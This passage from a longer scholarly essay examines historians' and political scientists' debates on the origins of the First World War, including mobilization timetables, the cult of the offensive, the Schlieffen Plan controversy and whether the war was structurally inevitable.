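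Trachtenberg's claim about what leaders knew is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Russian ministers understood what general mobilization would mean. They had less reason to fear partial mobilization, because on 27 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, told the British and French ambassadors that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only against Austria-Hungary. Two days later Bethmann warned Russia that continuing its preparations would force Germany to mobilize. Bethmann did not know about the plan to seize Liège. Some of the most important leaders therefore misjudged how close particular steps would bring them to war, even though they all knew they were running a risk.

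### Which parts of the thesis survive?

Taylor's claim that mobilization could not be stopped once it began is the weakest part of the timetable argument. Austria-Hungary mobilized during the crisis of 1912 and then stood down, so a government could stop a mobilization. However, the history of the Habsburg Monarchy reports that standing down left the army so bitter that Conrad would not agree to another mobilization unless war was certain. The great powers also had railways and mobilization plans during the crises of 1905–06, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13, yet none of them went to war with another.

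The timetable thesis is strongest for Germany. Its war plan made a Russian precaution an immediate danger and required Germany to respond by attacking. No other great power had tied mobilization so closely to crossing a neutral country's border. If Moltke's army had been able to assemble and wait, the German government would at least have had time to consider Grey's offer of 31 July.

The model of the householder and the burglar helps to separate how likely war seemed from how likely it had to seem before a government would strike. The railway plans made waiting more dangerous, above all for Germany, and so lowered the threshold for striking. Governments expected war mainly because of the quarrel over Serbia, Russia's decision not to back down again and Germany's decision to support its ally. But the plans added to that expectation, because each side could see the other preparing and took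 it as a sign of war. The expectation of war had stayed below the threshold in earlier crises, but it rose above it in the last days of July.

This reading assumes that the German government would have preferred peace, or at least a local war. Fritz Fischer, the West German historian who made German responsibility central to the debate, argued that Berlin already wanted war and waited for Russia to mobilize first so that it could blame Russia. In the same forum as Trachtenberg's essay, the political scientist Dale Copeland agrees that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, and thinks the order of the mobilizations is a distraction. If they are right, the timetables affected little beyond when the war began.

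Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, concludes that the railways did not lead directly to war but accelerated the competition between France and Germany over a longer period. Each line that one country built to the frontier gave the other a reason to build its own, as in Jervis's example of the railway to Seistan.

Jervis, who introduced the forum, says that when he teaches the prisoner's dilemma, a student occasionally asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" For July 1914, part of the answer is a small group of German staff officers. They had let the eastern plan lapse in 1913 and made the seizure of Liège the first act of any war, without telling the chancellor how this would affect his diplomacy.

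## Did leaders in 1914 overrate the advantage of attacking?

German planners intended to begin any war by seizing Liège because they believed that Germany had to win quickly or lose. Van Evera argued in 1984 that such beliefs, which he found all over Europe, were a principal cause of the First World War. He called them the cult of the offensive, a phrase that Joseph Joffre, the chief of the French general staff, also used in his memoirs. It means the belief that attackers had the advantage when in fact defenders did.

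### What soldiers believed about firepower

Defenders in trenches could fire repeating rifles and machine guns at attackers crossing open ground, while barbed wire slowed the attackers. Railways also helped defenders, who could bring up reserves by train while invaders had to march once they crossed the frontier. Europeans could have learned much of this from the American Civil War, later fighting in South Africa or the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, but Van Evera found that they largely overlooked these lessons.

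Joffre declared in 1912 that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, thought he could prove mathematically that better guns favour the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, the difference is 10,000.

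Foch's calculation leaves out the trench. If a man under cover is ten times as hard to hit as a man in the open, the attackers' 2,000 bullets do as much harm as 200 fired at men in the open, and the defenders are ahead by the equivalent of 800 bullets. At ten shots a minute instead of one, they are ahead by 8,000, so by Foch's own method faster guns strengthen the defence.

Other officers thought attacking would raise soldiers' morale enough to overcome firepower. Some in Belgium even wanted their small army to attack so that the great powers would not ignore Belgium.

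Many Germans also expected a successful attacker to gain allies, because they thought weaker states would join a strong power rather than unite against it. During the crisis, Moltke hoped that Belgium would come to terms once it saw how serious the situation was, but Belgium fought.

### Five dangers

Van Evera reasoned that states face five dangers when attackers really have the advantage. He argued that leaders who only imagine the advantage will behave the same way, and he found signs of all five dangers in 1914.

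1. States adopt more aggressive policies, because conquest looks cheap and safety seems to require more territory. Bethmann wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway.
2. Moving first brings a larger reward, because a small lead in troops lets an army take more ground.
3. States that expect to weaken are more tempted by preventive war. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years. Jagow later recalled Moltke telling him in May 1914 that there was no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still win.
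4. Governments try to present their rivals with accomplished facts, because the gains seem worth the risk. Austria-Hungary did this with its ultimatum and its declaration of war, and planned to crush Serbia before anyone could intervene. These tactics also left Russia, France and Britain little time to warn Germany how they would respond.
5. Governments keep more secrets, because information is worth more to an enemy. The German army's silence about Liège left British ministers unaware that German mobilization meant war, so they wasted effort on peace plans that assumed mobilized armies could wait.

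Van Evera tried to show that a belief in the advantage of attacking lay behind troubles that historians usually list separately. A larger Russian army, for example, frightened German leaders because they assumed it could overrun Germany. If they had trusted their own defences, they could have let Russia finish its build-up. He thought that if Europe had understood the power of defence, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have been "a minor and soon-forgotten disturbance".

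He also claimed that his argument holds whether or not Fischer was right that Germany wanted war. The cult could have led an aggressive Germany to expect easy conquests, or made a cautious Germany fear its neighbours. The theory is hard to refute because it fits almost any German motive.

### How much would a day's delay have cost?

Van Evera's evidence that leaders feared moving second is more specific. Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On 30 July Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Bethmann told one of his ambassadors that if Germany fell behind Russia, East and West Prussia and perhaps two more provinces would be at Russia's mercy.

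These fears give a government reason to go first only if it can get ahead before its rivals notice. During the crisis of 1912, Russian officers had been horrified to discover that Austria-Hungary had secretly mobilized in Galicia. In 1914 Sazonov hoped to keep even general mobilization secret, but red posters announced it, and the German ambassador brought one to the Russian foreign ministry.

Van Evera examined five decisions: Russia's preliminary measures, its partial mobilization, its general mobilization, France's preliminary measures and Germany's attack on Liège. Governments tried to conceal all but the Russian partial mobilization. Rivals usually noticed secret measures within six to eighteen hours and took another day or two to respond, so a government could gain a lead of two to four days at most. Leaders talked as if delays of one to three days mattered, so the lead they feared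 was about as large as the one a rival could gain.

He admitted that this does not prove what motivated the leaders. Because testimony is patchy, he had to infer their motives from their earlier beliefs, their circumstances and scattered clues. He concluded only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

Even this may overstate what some of the governments believed. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner. In an article in the same journal issue as Van Evera's, the American political scientist Jack Snyder (not Glenn Snyder) doubted that any army thought a two-day lead could win the war. According to a summary of the article, Knowledge Should Be Free's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), Snyder pointed out that armies unloaded their trains far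 enough from the frontier to be safe from a surprise attack. Nor did the powers race to mobilize as soon as Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum. He made a partial exception for Russia, which feared that Germany would strike France before Russia could help.

Joffre's estimate also calls for some caution, because he was a general trying to persuade ministers to let him mobilize. He may have believed it, but he had a reason to make delay sound dangerous.

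### Why did armies prefer to attack?

Snyder explained the cult of the offensive mainly by the interests of armies. Officers train for war and expect it, so they tend to think it better to fight before an enemy grows stronger. Attacking also lets them plan the opening moves instead of having to improvise a defense. Offensive plans leave diplomats less to do, and the promise of a short, easy victory brings an army prestige and money. Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1989) concludes that an army's doctrine may depend more on its needs as an organization than on what its weapons can do.

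Civilians can keep these preferences in check, and Snyder thought offensive strategies prevailed where relations between soldiers and politicians had broken down. In France they broke down over the Dreyfus affair, in which the army wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason and resisted admitting it. Republican politicians then shortened military service from three years to two and wanted reservists to play a larger part in war. Both sides agreed that only a disciplined, long-serving army could carry out an offensive, so officers who wanted longer service had a reason to insist that France attack. In 1911 Joffre and his allies discredited General Victor-Constant Michel, who had proposed using reservists to defend the Belgian border. Joffre replaced Michel, and three-year service returned in 1913.

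Russia's generals disagreed about which enemy to attack, and nobody settled the argument. Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany because he doubted that Russia could cope alone if France fell. Mikhail Alekseev and other regional commanders wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Both groups had powerful supporters, so Russia planned both offensives and gave neither enough troops.

The elder Moltke had come to think by the 1890s that defence was stronger, and in 1890 he proposed a defensive strategy. After Schlieffen became chief of staff in 1891, the German general staff refused to consider it. War games around 1900 suggested that a small German force could hold off a French attack. In 1912 the staff tested a main offensive against Russia. The organizers added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French attack in the west and made the German defence there unrealistically small, and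 the French broke through.

On Snyder's account, German planners had evidence against the offensive but did not change their plans in response. Schlieffen saw how well defenders had done in the Russo-Japanese War and concluded that attackers would have to try harder.

### Did German leaders expect a short war?

Keir Lieber thought this account was out of date. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), he used recent historical research to argue that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open". In his view, they provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He also argued that they did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first.

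*The New History of World War I* (Knowledge Should Be Free, 2021), a detailed summary of the article, sets out the evidence, much of it from the historian Stig Förster. The elder Moltke thought it very unlikely that any country could repeat Prussia's quick victory over France, because all the powers now had fast railways. Schlieffen and the younger Moltke shared many of his worries. Senior staff officers expected that if the opening attack failed, the war would become a series of huge battles of attrition. The younger Moltke's decision not to invade the Netherlands also suggests he thought the war might be long. He wanted a neutral neighbour through which Germany could keep trading, which would have mattered little in a six-week war.

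Lieber also argued that German officers welcomed the news of Russian and French mobilization, rather than being frightened into war by it, because the German public would support a war that looked defensive. Van Evera had already quoted Admiral Georg von Müller, a close adviser to Wilhelm, who wrote as war broke out that the mood was "brilliant" because the government had succeeded in making Germany look like the victim.

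This evidence makes statements such as Moltke's warning of 29 July hard to interpret. A general who feared being late would have said that the situation was getting worse every day, but so would one who wanted war and needed to hurry a hesitant chancellor. Van Evera inferred the motive from such statements, but the celebrations that Lieber describes suggest that some of the statements were meant to persuade.

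Lieber's evidence about the civilian leaders is less convincing. He argued that by 1911 or 1912 Germany was nearly certain that Britain would join a continental war. Yet Van Evera quotes Jagow saying on 26 July 1914 that "we are sure of England's neutrality", and Bethmann tried to restrain Vienna a few days later. Bethmann's alarm is hard to explain if he had already accepted a war with Britain.

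Lieber's challenge also deals mainly with Germany, whereas four of Van Evera's five decisions were Russian or French. Stevenson's *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (2016) describes how Russia and France adopted more offensive plans in the last years of peace. France replaced a plan to counter-attack with one for a headlong offensive into Germany, and Russia replaced a cautious plan with one for invading both its enemies at once. The private expectations of German officers cannot explain these choices.

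### Was the Schlieffen Plan a real war plan?

Lieber also denied that Germany had a bold design for quick victory. The usual account of that design is based on a memorandum Schlieffen wrote around the time he retired at the end of 1905. According to the Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan*, the aim was to beat France in about six weeks by sending German armies round the French border fortresses to strike from the side and rear. The younger Moltke adapted the details but, on this account, kept the principle until August 1914.

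Terence Zuber, a retired American army officer with a doctorate in history, rejected this account in 1999. He had worked with documents from East German archives and claimed there had never been a Schlieffen Plan. According to CT in World War 1's *The Schlieffen Plan, part 1*, Schlieffen's memorandum used 24 divisions that did not exist. Zuber thought Schlieffen had written it to show the government how many more soldiers he needed. Schlieffen never tested the plan in a war game, and he kept the memorandum among his private papers, which his daughters inherited.

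In *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, Zuber argues that the famous plan dates from after the war, when German generals claimed that they had lost the Battle of the Marne only because the younger Moltke had spoiled Schlieffen's perfect design. According to Zuber, the army meant to let the French attack near the border, defeat them there and counter-attack. If the French did not attack, the Germans would go through Belgium to get behind the French fortresses. In his account, they advanced deep into France in 1914 only because their first battles went better than expected.

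Other historians disputed this argument for more than a decade. Terence Holmes and Robert Foley exchanged articles with Zuber in the journal *War in History*. In Ehlert, Epkenhans and colleagues' *The Schlieffen Plan* (2021), Foley credits Zuber with giving historians a much more detailed picture of German planning, though he calls the Schlieffen Plan "a war plan" in his chapter's title. Gerhard Gross said he had found new documents showing that the plan was real. In *There Never Was a 'Schlieffen Plan'* (2010), Zuber replied that Gross had described the documents inaccurately and that they proved the opposite.

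*The Schlieffen Plan, part 3*, from CT in World War 1, reports the historian Annika Mombauer's conclusion that the debate has "very little consequence" for what is known about the war's origins. She is largely right about responsibility for the war, because Germany invaded Belgium whatever its generals called the plan. The debate matters more for the cult of the offensive. If Zuber is right, the best-known example of reckless faith in attack was partly an argument about the army's budget. Even in Zuber's version, the army was under time pressure, since it had to take Liège in the first days and had no current plan for a war against Russia alone.

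### Attacking without much faith in attack

Jack Snyder replied to Lieber in 2008, and the two debated the issue in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*. Their main disagreement was already clear in their earlier articles. Lieber took German officers' expectation of a long war as evidence that they understood modern warfare and wanted dominance enough to accept such a war. Snyder had described officers who knew their plan was seriously flawed but kept it because every alternative seemed worse to them. In his account, doubts in early drafts disappeared from later ones although nobody had resolved them.

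The two accounts agree more than they seem to about what the officers knew. The National Interest's *The Great War* argues that professional soldiers understood the defensive power of the new weapons, but thought that no economy could stand a long war and that only an offensive could make the war short. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) likewise traces the German plan to the wish to avoid a long war of attrition.

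Suppose a German staff officer thinks that an immediate attack has a 30 per cent chance of winning the war and that waiting has a 10 per cent chance. The officer expects the attack to fail but will still recommend it, as impatiently as someone who believes that attacking is easy. Changing the officer's mind would require showing that Germany could survive by defending itself, not just that most attacks fail.

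A strong defence can even be a reason to attack early. Once invaders dig in, they gain the defender's advantages, and the other side has to attack to get its land back. Germany held most of Belgium and much of northern France for four years. Förster's research suggests that German planners hoped to take as much ground as possible before the war of attrition set in. The ten to twelve miles a day that Joffre feared losing would have been very hard to win back. This weakens Van Evera's claim that leaders who understood the power of defence could easily have let their rivals go first.

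Lieber's evidence about the long war does not settle what German leaders wanted. A government that sought to dominate Europe might accept a long war, but so might one that feared Russia and expected a later war to be worse. Stevenson finds the evidence inconclusive on whether Germany built up its army to start a general war, although its leaders had considered starting one from at least 1912. The "new history" may also come to look less settled. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* notes that each consensus about the war's origins has proved "fragile and short-lived".

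### Can evidence correct a false belief?

An imagined first-mover advantage can cause a war as easily as a real one. In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to strike, a government would strike if it put the chance of being attacked above one-third when being struck first meant a loss of 100, or above 80 per cent when it meant a loss of 65. A government acts on the loss it expects, so if the true loss is 65 but ministers believe it is 100, they will strike when they see a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, which they would not do if they knew the true figure.

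The remedy depends on whether the advantage of attacking is real. If it is, governments have to reduce it, for example by protecting their forces or agreeing to limit certain weapons. If it is imaginary, better evidence may be enough, and a government can look for that evidence without its rival's agreement. It helps even if only one side learns the truth, because that side no longer has a reason to strike early. The same distinction applies to a government that believes the first country to build some AI system will gain a decisive lead.

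But the evidence has to reach people who are willing to use it. Before 1914 there was evidence from recent wars and war games, but the German officers who judged it belonged to the organization whose plans were in question. If Snyder is right, the remedy is to have civilians who can read the war plans, question the games and order alternatives. Neither Bethmann nor his predecessor Bernhard von Bülow did any of this, and Bülow deferred to Schlieffen when he learned of the plan to violate Belgian neutrality.

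If Lieber is right, lessons about machine guns would have changed little, because the general staff already expected terrible losses. German leaders who wanted to dominate Europe would have backed down only if they expected to lose. Those who attacked because they saw no other way to survive against two enemies needed evidence that defence could work, such as their own war games from around 1900, in which a small force had held the French frontier.

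## Was the First World War structurally inevitable?

Germany's leaders could have given the same orders in August 1914 whether they wanted to dominate Europe or feared Russia. Their motives matter to the larger dispute over whether different leaders could have kept the peace. People who call the war structurally inevitable can mean one of three things.

- **Structure made the war possible.** This is Waltz's permissive cause, anarchy, and hardly anyone denies it.
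- **Structure made the war likely.** Alliances, armaments and shifts in power raised the chance of a general war so much that replacing any one leader would have lowered it only a little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk is a claim of this kind.
- **Structure made the war inevitable.** A general war would have come, in 1914 or soon after, whoever governed and whatever happened in Sarajevo.

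Evidence that the war was not inevitable often does not refute the claim that it was likely. In *July Crisis*, the British historian Otte complains that much of the literature tacitly assumes that a series of crises and impersonal forces made war in 1914 inevitable. Otte replies that small groups of people around the rulers made the decisions, often haphazardly. This is a good argument against the view that nothing could have stopped the war, but a weaker one against the view that most people in their position would have decided much the same.

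### Fischer's charge against Germany

In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles blamed Germany and its allies for the war. Many historians softened that judgement in the 1920s, and Fritz Fischer revived it in two books published in German in 1961 and 1969. Fischer argued that German leaders decided in early July 1914 to use the archduke's murder to start a war against France and Russia. In his account, they wanted Germany to become a world power, and the ruling classes hoped that success abroad would ease social tensions at home. If Fischer is right, structural conditions made the war possible, but the decisions of German leaders caused it.

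Fischer gave great weight to a meeting on 8 December 1912, later known as the "War Council", between Wilhelm II and his senior commanders. Moltke wanted war, "the sooner the better". Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, preferred to wait a year and a half. War began about a year and a half later, and Fischer concluded that the men at the meeting had decided on it.

Almost no historian now accepts this. John Röhl, who discovered the fullest record of the meeting and passed it to Fischer, still holds Germany responsible but thinks Fischer misread the meeting. In *Beginning the Great War*, a round table with Levy, Mulligan and colleagues (2014), Röhl describes the meeting as a retreat. Germany had been ready to fight if Russia went to war over Serbia, but its leaders drew back after Britain warned that it would not let Germany crush France.

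In the 2017 forum by Jervis and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg checked some of Fischer's other evidence. Fischer wrote that after the War Council the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, saw a need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. The memorandum he cited records Bethmann calling the armed forces' new proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbidding any press campaign for them. Fischer also quoted Bethmann as admitting on 30 July 1914 that Russia did not want war and that Austria-Hungary had forced it to mobilize. Bethmann was summarizing what the Russian foreign minister had said, and was talking about partial mobilization, since Berlin did not learn of the general mobilization until the next morning. Fischer also claimed that the foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote that a struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that the present was the best moment for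 it. Jagow's letter mentions no such struggle and argues that Russia was not ready to fight, so the war with Serbia could stay local.

Stephen Schuker, an American historian who replied to Trachtenberg in the forum, thinks these criticisms are greatly exaggerated. According to Jervis's summary, Schuker points to the difficult conditions of Fischer's research and finds most of Fischer's readings convincing. But all three mistakes make Germany look more deliberate than the documents show. They weaken the claim that Germany had a plan much more than the claim that it behaved recklessly, which rests on its promise to support Austria-Hungary whatever followed.

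### Spreading the blame

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) shifted attention to the other capitals. Clark, an Australian historian at Cambridge, gives a large role to Serbian nationalists, who claimed territory inside Austria-Hungary. Russia encouraged them, and France promised to stand by Russia. Clark also thinks the Western powers had stopped seeing Austria-Hungary as a necessary part of the European order and instead saw Europe as two opposing blocs. In every capital, leaders relied on one-sided stories about their own conduct and their rivals'.

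Röhl noted in 2014 that the book had already sold more than 300,000 copies in Germany, and suspected that its success owed much to a popular wish for a past without guilt. But views also changed outside Germany. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, 2014), an American historian's survey of the research, places more blame than before on Serbia, Russia and the Franco-Russian alliance, while keeping Germany central.

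The claim that everyone was responsible for the war often counts against a structural explanation. If war required reckless decisions in several capitals, a wiser decision in any one of them would have prevented it. Jack Levy identifies two such decisions. Austria-Hungary would not have attacked Serbia without Germany's promise of support, and Germany could not have pushed Austria-Hungary into a war its leaders did not want. Clark's account includes many decisions that might have gone differently, so it fits best with the claim that structure made the war possible.

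Paul Schroeder, an American historian whose work influenced Clark's argument, came much closer to calling the war inevitable and used the phrase "an Unavoidable War" in the title of an essay. He argued that the older great-power system had worked because no power pushed another too far. In his view, Russia and its Western partners abandoned that restraint and expected Austria-Hungary to do nothing while Serbia slowly strangled it. The structure in this argument consists of rules and habits, and has little to do with railways or guns.

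### A war that few people expected

In 2007 the historians Holger Afflerbach and David Stevenson edited a collection called *An Improbable War?* Its contributors disagreed about whether the war had been improbable. Röhl defended the view that Germany and Austria-Hungary were responsible for it, and Schroeder wrote about Austria-Hungary's predicament. Afflerbach argued that Europeans before 1914 widely thought a great war improbable, and that this confidence made governments readier to take risks.

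The long-term record gave them some reason for confidence. Levy counts only four wars between great powers after 1815, all between 1853 and 1871, and they lasted less than a year on average. The peace that followed was the longest among the European great powers in at least four centuries. Two widely read authors, Ivan Bloch in 1899 and Norman Angell in 1910, had explained why a great war would be ruinous for everyone.

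Short-term signs were good too. Otte writes that 1914 "should have been an unremarkable year", since the Balkan wars had ended and diplomats were talking of détente. Threats of force, Otte adds, were an ordinary diplomatic tool, and governments had grown used to crises that ended without war. By mid-July it seemed late to start a war, because previous wars of the period had begun earlier in the year.

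Levy disagrees about how stable Europe was. Russia's growing strength had convinced German leaders that by 1917 they could no longer be confident of winning a two-front war. Levy gives the most weight to forces in the international system and the least to the perceptions and choices of individual leaders. But Levy points out that nearly the same alliances had existed in the crises of 1911 and 1912–13, which ended peacefully. Levy therefore thinks that structure made the war likely but not inevitable.

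A war can be unlikely in any one crisis and still be likely over a decade. Suppose each of the five crises from 1905 to 1914 had a one-in-five chance of leading to general war. The chance that the first four would all end peacefully is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so a diplomat in 1913 could have concluded that the system worked. Yet the chance of war in at least one of the five is about 67 per cent. If each crisis had instead had a one-in-two chance of leading to war, the chance of four peaceful outcomes would have been only about 6 per cent. The peaceful outcomes of the earlier crises are therefore good evidence that war was not inevitable, but they are compatible with a dangerous system.

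### If the archduke had lived

Princip nearly missed his chance. Another conspirator had thrown a bomb at the archduke's car that morning but failed to kill him, and Princip fired only after the driver took a wrong turn and stopped close by. Weeks earlier, the Serbian envoy in Vienna had passed on a warning about the visit, but it was too vague to have any effect.

Richard Ned Lebow, an American political scientist, has done the most to give such accidents a place in theory. He argues that the war required several largely separate developments in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg to occur at about the same time, and that the assassination did much to connect them. In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* (2014), he imagines how the twentieth century might have gone had the plot failed.

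A different incident might not have had the same effect, because the assassination of Franz Ferdinand also removed someone who might have restrained Austria-Hungary. He had held back the war party in Vienna in 1913, as Otte points out in the round table with Levy and colleagues, whereas the old emperor, Franz Joseph, did not do so in 1914. Some of the pressure for war would also have changed with time. A German general who wanted to fight Russia before 1917 would have lost that argument once the year had passed, though by then a stronger Russia might have brought new dangers.

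Russia is a similar test case. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who headed the Russian army's mobilization section in 1914, wrote in 1923 that war could have been avoided if two earlier military leaders had still been in charge. Russian policy had also depended on particular ministers. Piotr Stolypin, the prime minister until he was assassinated in 1911, insisted that Russia must avoid war, and Kokovtsov, who largely agreed, lost office early in 1914. The same court and newspapers might have pushed any minister towards supporting Serbia, but Stolypin had faced the same Germany and many of the same newspapers.

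Lebow's *Lessons of World War I* (2018) adds that leaders in 1914 tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else. On 30 July Bethmann told Prussian ministers that most governments and peoples were peaceable, but that "control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". Yet he had recently encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, and he could still try to restrain it and withhold an ultimatum. Statements like his are weak evidence that leaders had no choice, but better evidence that they felt they had none, which may have been nearly as dangerous.

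### Did any government want a general war?

Trachtenberg accepts that preventive thinking influenced Germany in 1914. Bethmann said in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". But Trachtenberg argues that the same kind of thinking existed among Germany's enemies.

General Édouard de Castelnau, the French army's second-ranking officer, wrote on 30 July that from a strategic point of view there would never be a better occasion for war. That day the Russian military attaché noticed "unconcealed joy" in the French general staff, much like the "beaming faces" a Bavarian officer saw in the Berlin war ministry a day later. On 6 August, after fighting had started, President Raymond Poincaré thought the worst outcome would be Germany accepting an American offer of mediation, because mediation would leave Germany as strong as before. The Russian war minister, Sukhomlinov, had said in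 November 1912 that it would be profitable to begin the war as soon as possible.

Trachtenberg acknowledges that some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Castelnau privately believed that the army would be better prepared in a year. Sukhomlinov talked tough in official meetings in July 1914 but informally made sure that the foreign minister knew how weak Russia was.

Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, objects that the parallel confuses two questions. A government considering preventive war asks whether to start a war or stay at peace while it declines. Copeland argues that the French believed Germany would attack anyway, so they were asking only whether they would fight with or without Russia as an ally. France and Russia would both have preferred peace if Germany had allowed it.

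Copeland wants historians to rank every outcome a government might have faced. The table compares three views of how Germany ranked the outcomes from best to worst. A "local war" is between Austria-Hungary and Serbia alone, and a "continental war" also includes Germany, France and Russia but not Britain.

| Germany's order of preference | Trachtenberg, as Copeland reads him | Levy | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
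| Best | Local war | Local war | Continental war |
| Middle | Negotiated peace | Continental war | Local war |
| Worst | Continental war | Negotiated peace | Negotiated peace |

If the first ranking is right, Germany was playing chicken, and either side might have swerved. If Copeland's is right, no offer could have satisfied Germany, because even letting Austria-Hungary crush Serbia was only its second choice. In Levy's ranking, a local war might have satisfied Germany, and the outcome depended on whether Britain stayed out. Bethmann's worst outcome was a world war that included Britain.

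As evidence, Copeland notes that Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the winter of 1912–13 but urged it on in July 1914, after strengthening the German army. In February 1913 Bethmann advised Vienna against using force while there was a prospect of settling the conflict under much better conditions. He also notes that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914, although its army would not be ready to attack Russia for weeks. Copeland thinks Bethmann wanted to prevent Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a last-minute settlement. When London seemed to promise French neutrality that afternoon, Moltke remarked bitterly that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

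Copeland also quotes the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's secretary. On 8 July Riezler recorded Bethmann as saying that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have a chance of splitting its enemies. Copeland takes "still" to mean that splitting them was the second-best result. One word is weak evidence for that, especially as Röhl says that Riezler later rewrote the published diary for July 1914 to make German policy look better. If so, Riezler would have had little reason to add an incriminating remark, so the passage may well be genuine in substance, but its exact wording proves little.

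Bethmann's behaviour on the night of 29–30 July fits Copeland's ranking poorly, because he pressed Vienna to accept a settlement. Levy attributes this partly to news of Russian mobilization but mainly to a telegram from London that convinced Bethmann that Britain would fight. Copeland and Schuker think such hesitations had more to do with getting Russia to take the blame, and Bethmann's telegrams to Vienna could fit that motive too. But if Röhl is right, Germany also backed down just after a British warning in December 1912, and two such reversals make Levy's ranking the most plausible of the three. They also suggest that a clear British warning early in July might have prevented the war, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it was inevitable.

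### Can Germany be to blame if the system was the cause?

If only one government wanted a general war, the cause would seem to lie in that government. Replacing it with one that preferred peace would have removed the danger, so the war would fail the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe use to identify structural risk. Fischer's account, which explains German policy by ambition and domestic politics, leads to this conclusion.

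Copeland blames Germany at least as firmly as Fischer does, but he finds the underlying cause of the war in a shift of power between states. In his account, German leaders wanted war because Russia was growing and they expected to be at its mercy. They were not fighting to protect their own class, since they expected that even a victorious war might bring revolution at home. Any government in Berlin would have faced the same Russian growth. Fearon similarly uses a shift of power to explain why a declining state may attack.

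Schuker doubts that another government in Germany's position would have done the same. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its forces, and in Schuker's view they went to war over a hypothetical threat. Jervis finds their fears more reasonable because, under anarchy, a state has to consider what a stronger neighbour could do later, whatever that neighbour intends now.

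There are two better reasons to doubt that the war was inevitable. William Mulligan, a historian at University College Dublin, notes that soldiers, especially in Germany, had urged preventive wars on several occasions since 1871, and that civilian leaders had always refused. Declining power may have made such proposals more common, but it did not make governments accept them. The decline was also partly Germany's own doing. The historian Niall Ferguson calculates that Germany spent only about 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence on the eve of the war. He argues that it could have afforded to keep up with its neighbours, but that its domestic politics and institutions prevented it. A different tax system might have made Germany much less afraid of falling behind.

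Jervis makes a similar point about foreign policy. Germany's conduct after the assassination may have been reasonable for a country with enemies on both sides, but its earlier behaviour had helped bring those enemies together. Germany had therefore partly created the structure its leaders faced in 1914.

Mulligan points out that if Russia had decided not to support Serbia, even a German government determined to go to war would have lost its justification for doing so. This doesn't make Russia equally guilty, since a state can defend a client for good reasons. But it means that explaining why Germany wanted war is not enough to explain why a general war happened.

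### Did Schelling learn the wrong lesson?

Gavin, an American historian, uses this scholarship to criticize the theory of crisis stability. Gavin argues that Schelling and his colleagues feared accidental war and unplanned escalation because of a "distorted reading" of July 1914. In the extreme version of that reading, nobody wanted war and one military precaution set off the next. In a milder version, the war could have stayed local if military pressures had not spread it. Gavin replies that most historians now explain the war as the result of political choices.

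The mistake matters because the right remedy depends on what causes wars. Changing the weapons can make governments safer if weapons and their deployment cause wars, but it may do little good if wars come from political quarrels. Gavin notes that the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century was the naval race between Britain and France, who did not come close to war with each other. He agrees with Trachtenberg that strategists should have asked what governments could have done politically, during the July crisis and in the years before it.

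Gavin grants that the early strategists, who remembered Pearl Harbor and did not yet have satellites to watch Soviet bases, had understandable reasons to fear a surprise attack. He also still finds stability an illuminating way to look at weapons.

A defender of Schelling can accept the new history and keep the theory. Schelling's model does not depend on any historical example, and the bombers of 1958 were vulnerable on their airfields whatever had happened in 1914. Trachtenberg, arguing against Fischer, notes that if a heavy smoker dies in a plane crash, the smoking is irrelevant to the death. The crash doesn't show that smoking is safe, however, and crisis instability could likewise be dangerous even if it didn't cause the war in 1914.

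Gavin's target may also be somewhat too broad. Mulligan accepts that there is "some truth" in the idea of war by timetable, because Germany's plan required it to invade France and Belgium whatever the quarrel was about. This supports the milder version of the idea for Germany, but not the extreme version in which nobody made a choice.

However, this defence leaves open whether the mechanism is strong enough to matter in practice, and 1914 was the main evidence that it had once helped to produce a catastrophe. Without 1914, only two of the three pre-emptive wars on Dan Reiter's list remain, and neither began as an accident between governments that had no serious quarrel. Governments can still use Schelling's model to identify which weapons would be dangerous in a crisis, but not to estimate how often a crisis will become that dangerous.

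### What can one war prove?

Great powers went to war in 1914 after forty years of peace and despite warnings that everyone would lose. This single case refutes the claim that such wars never happen, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they will.

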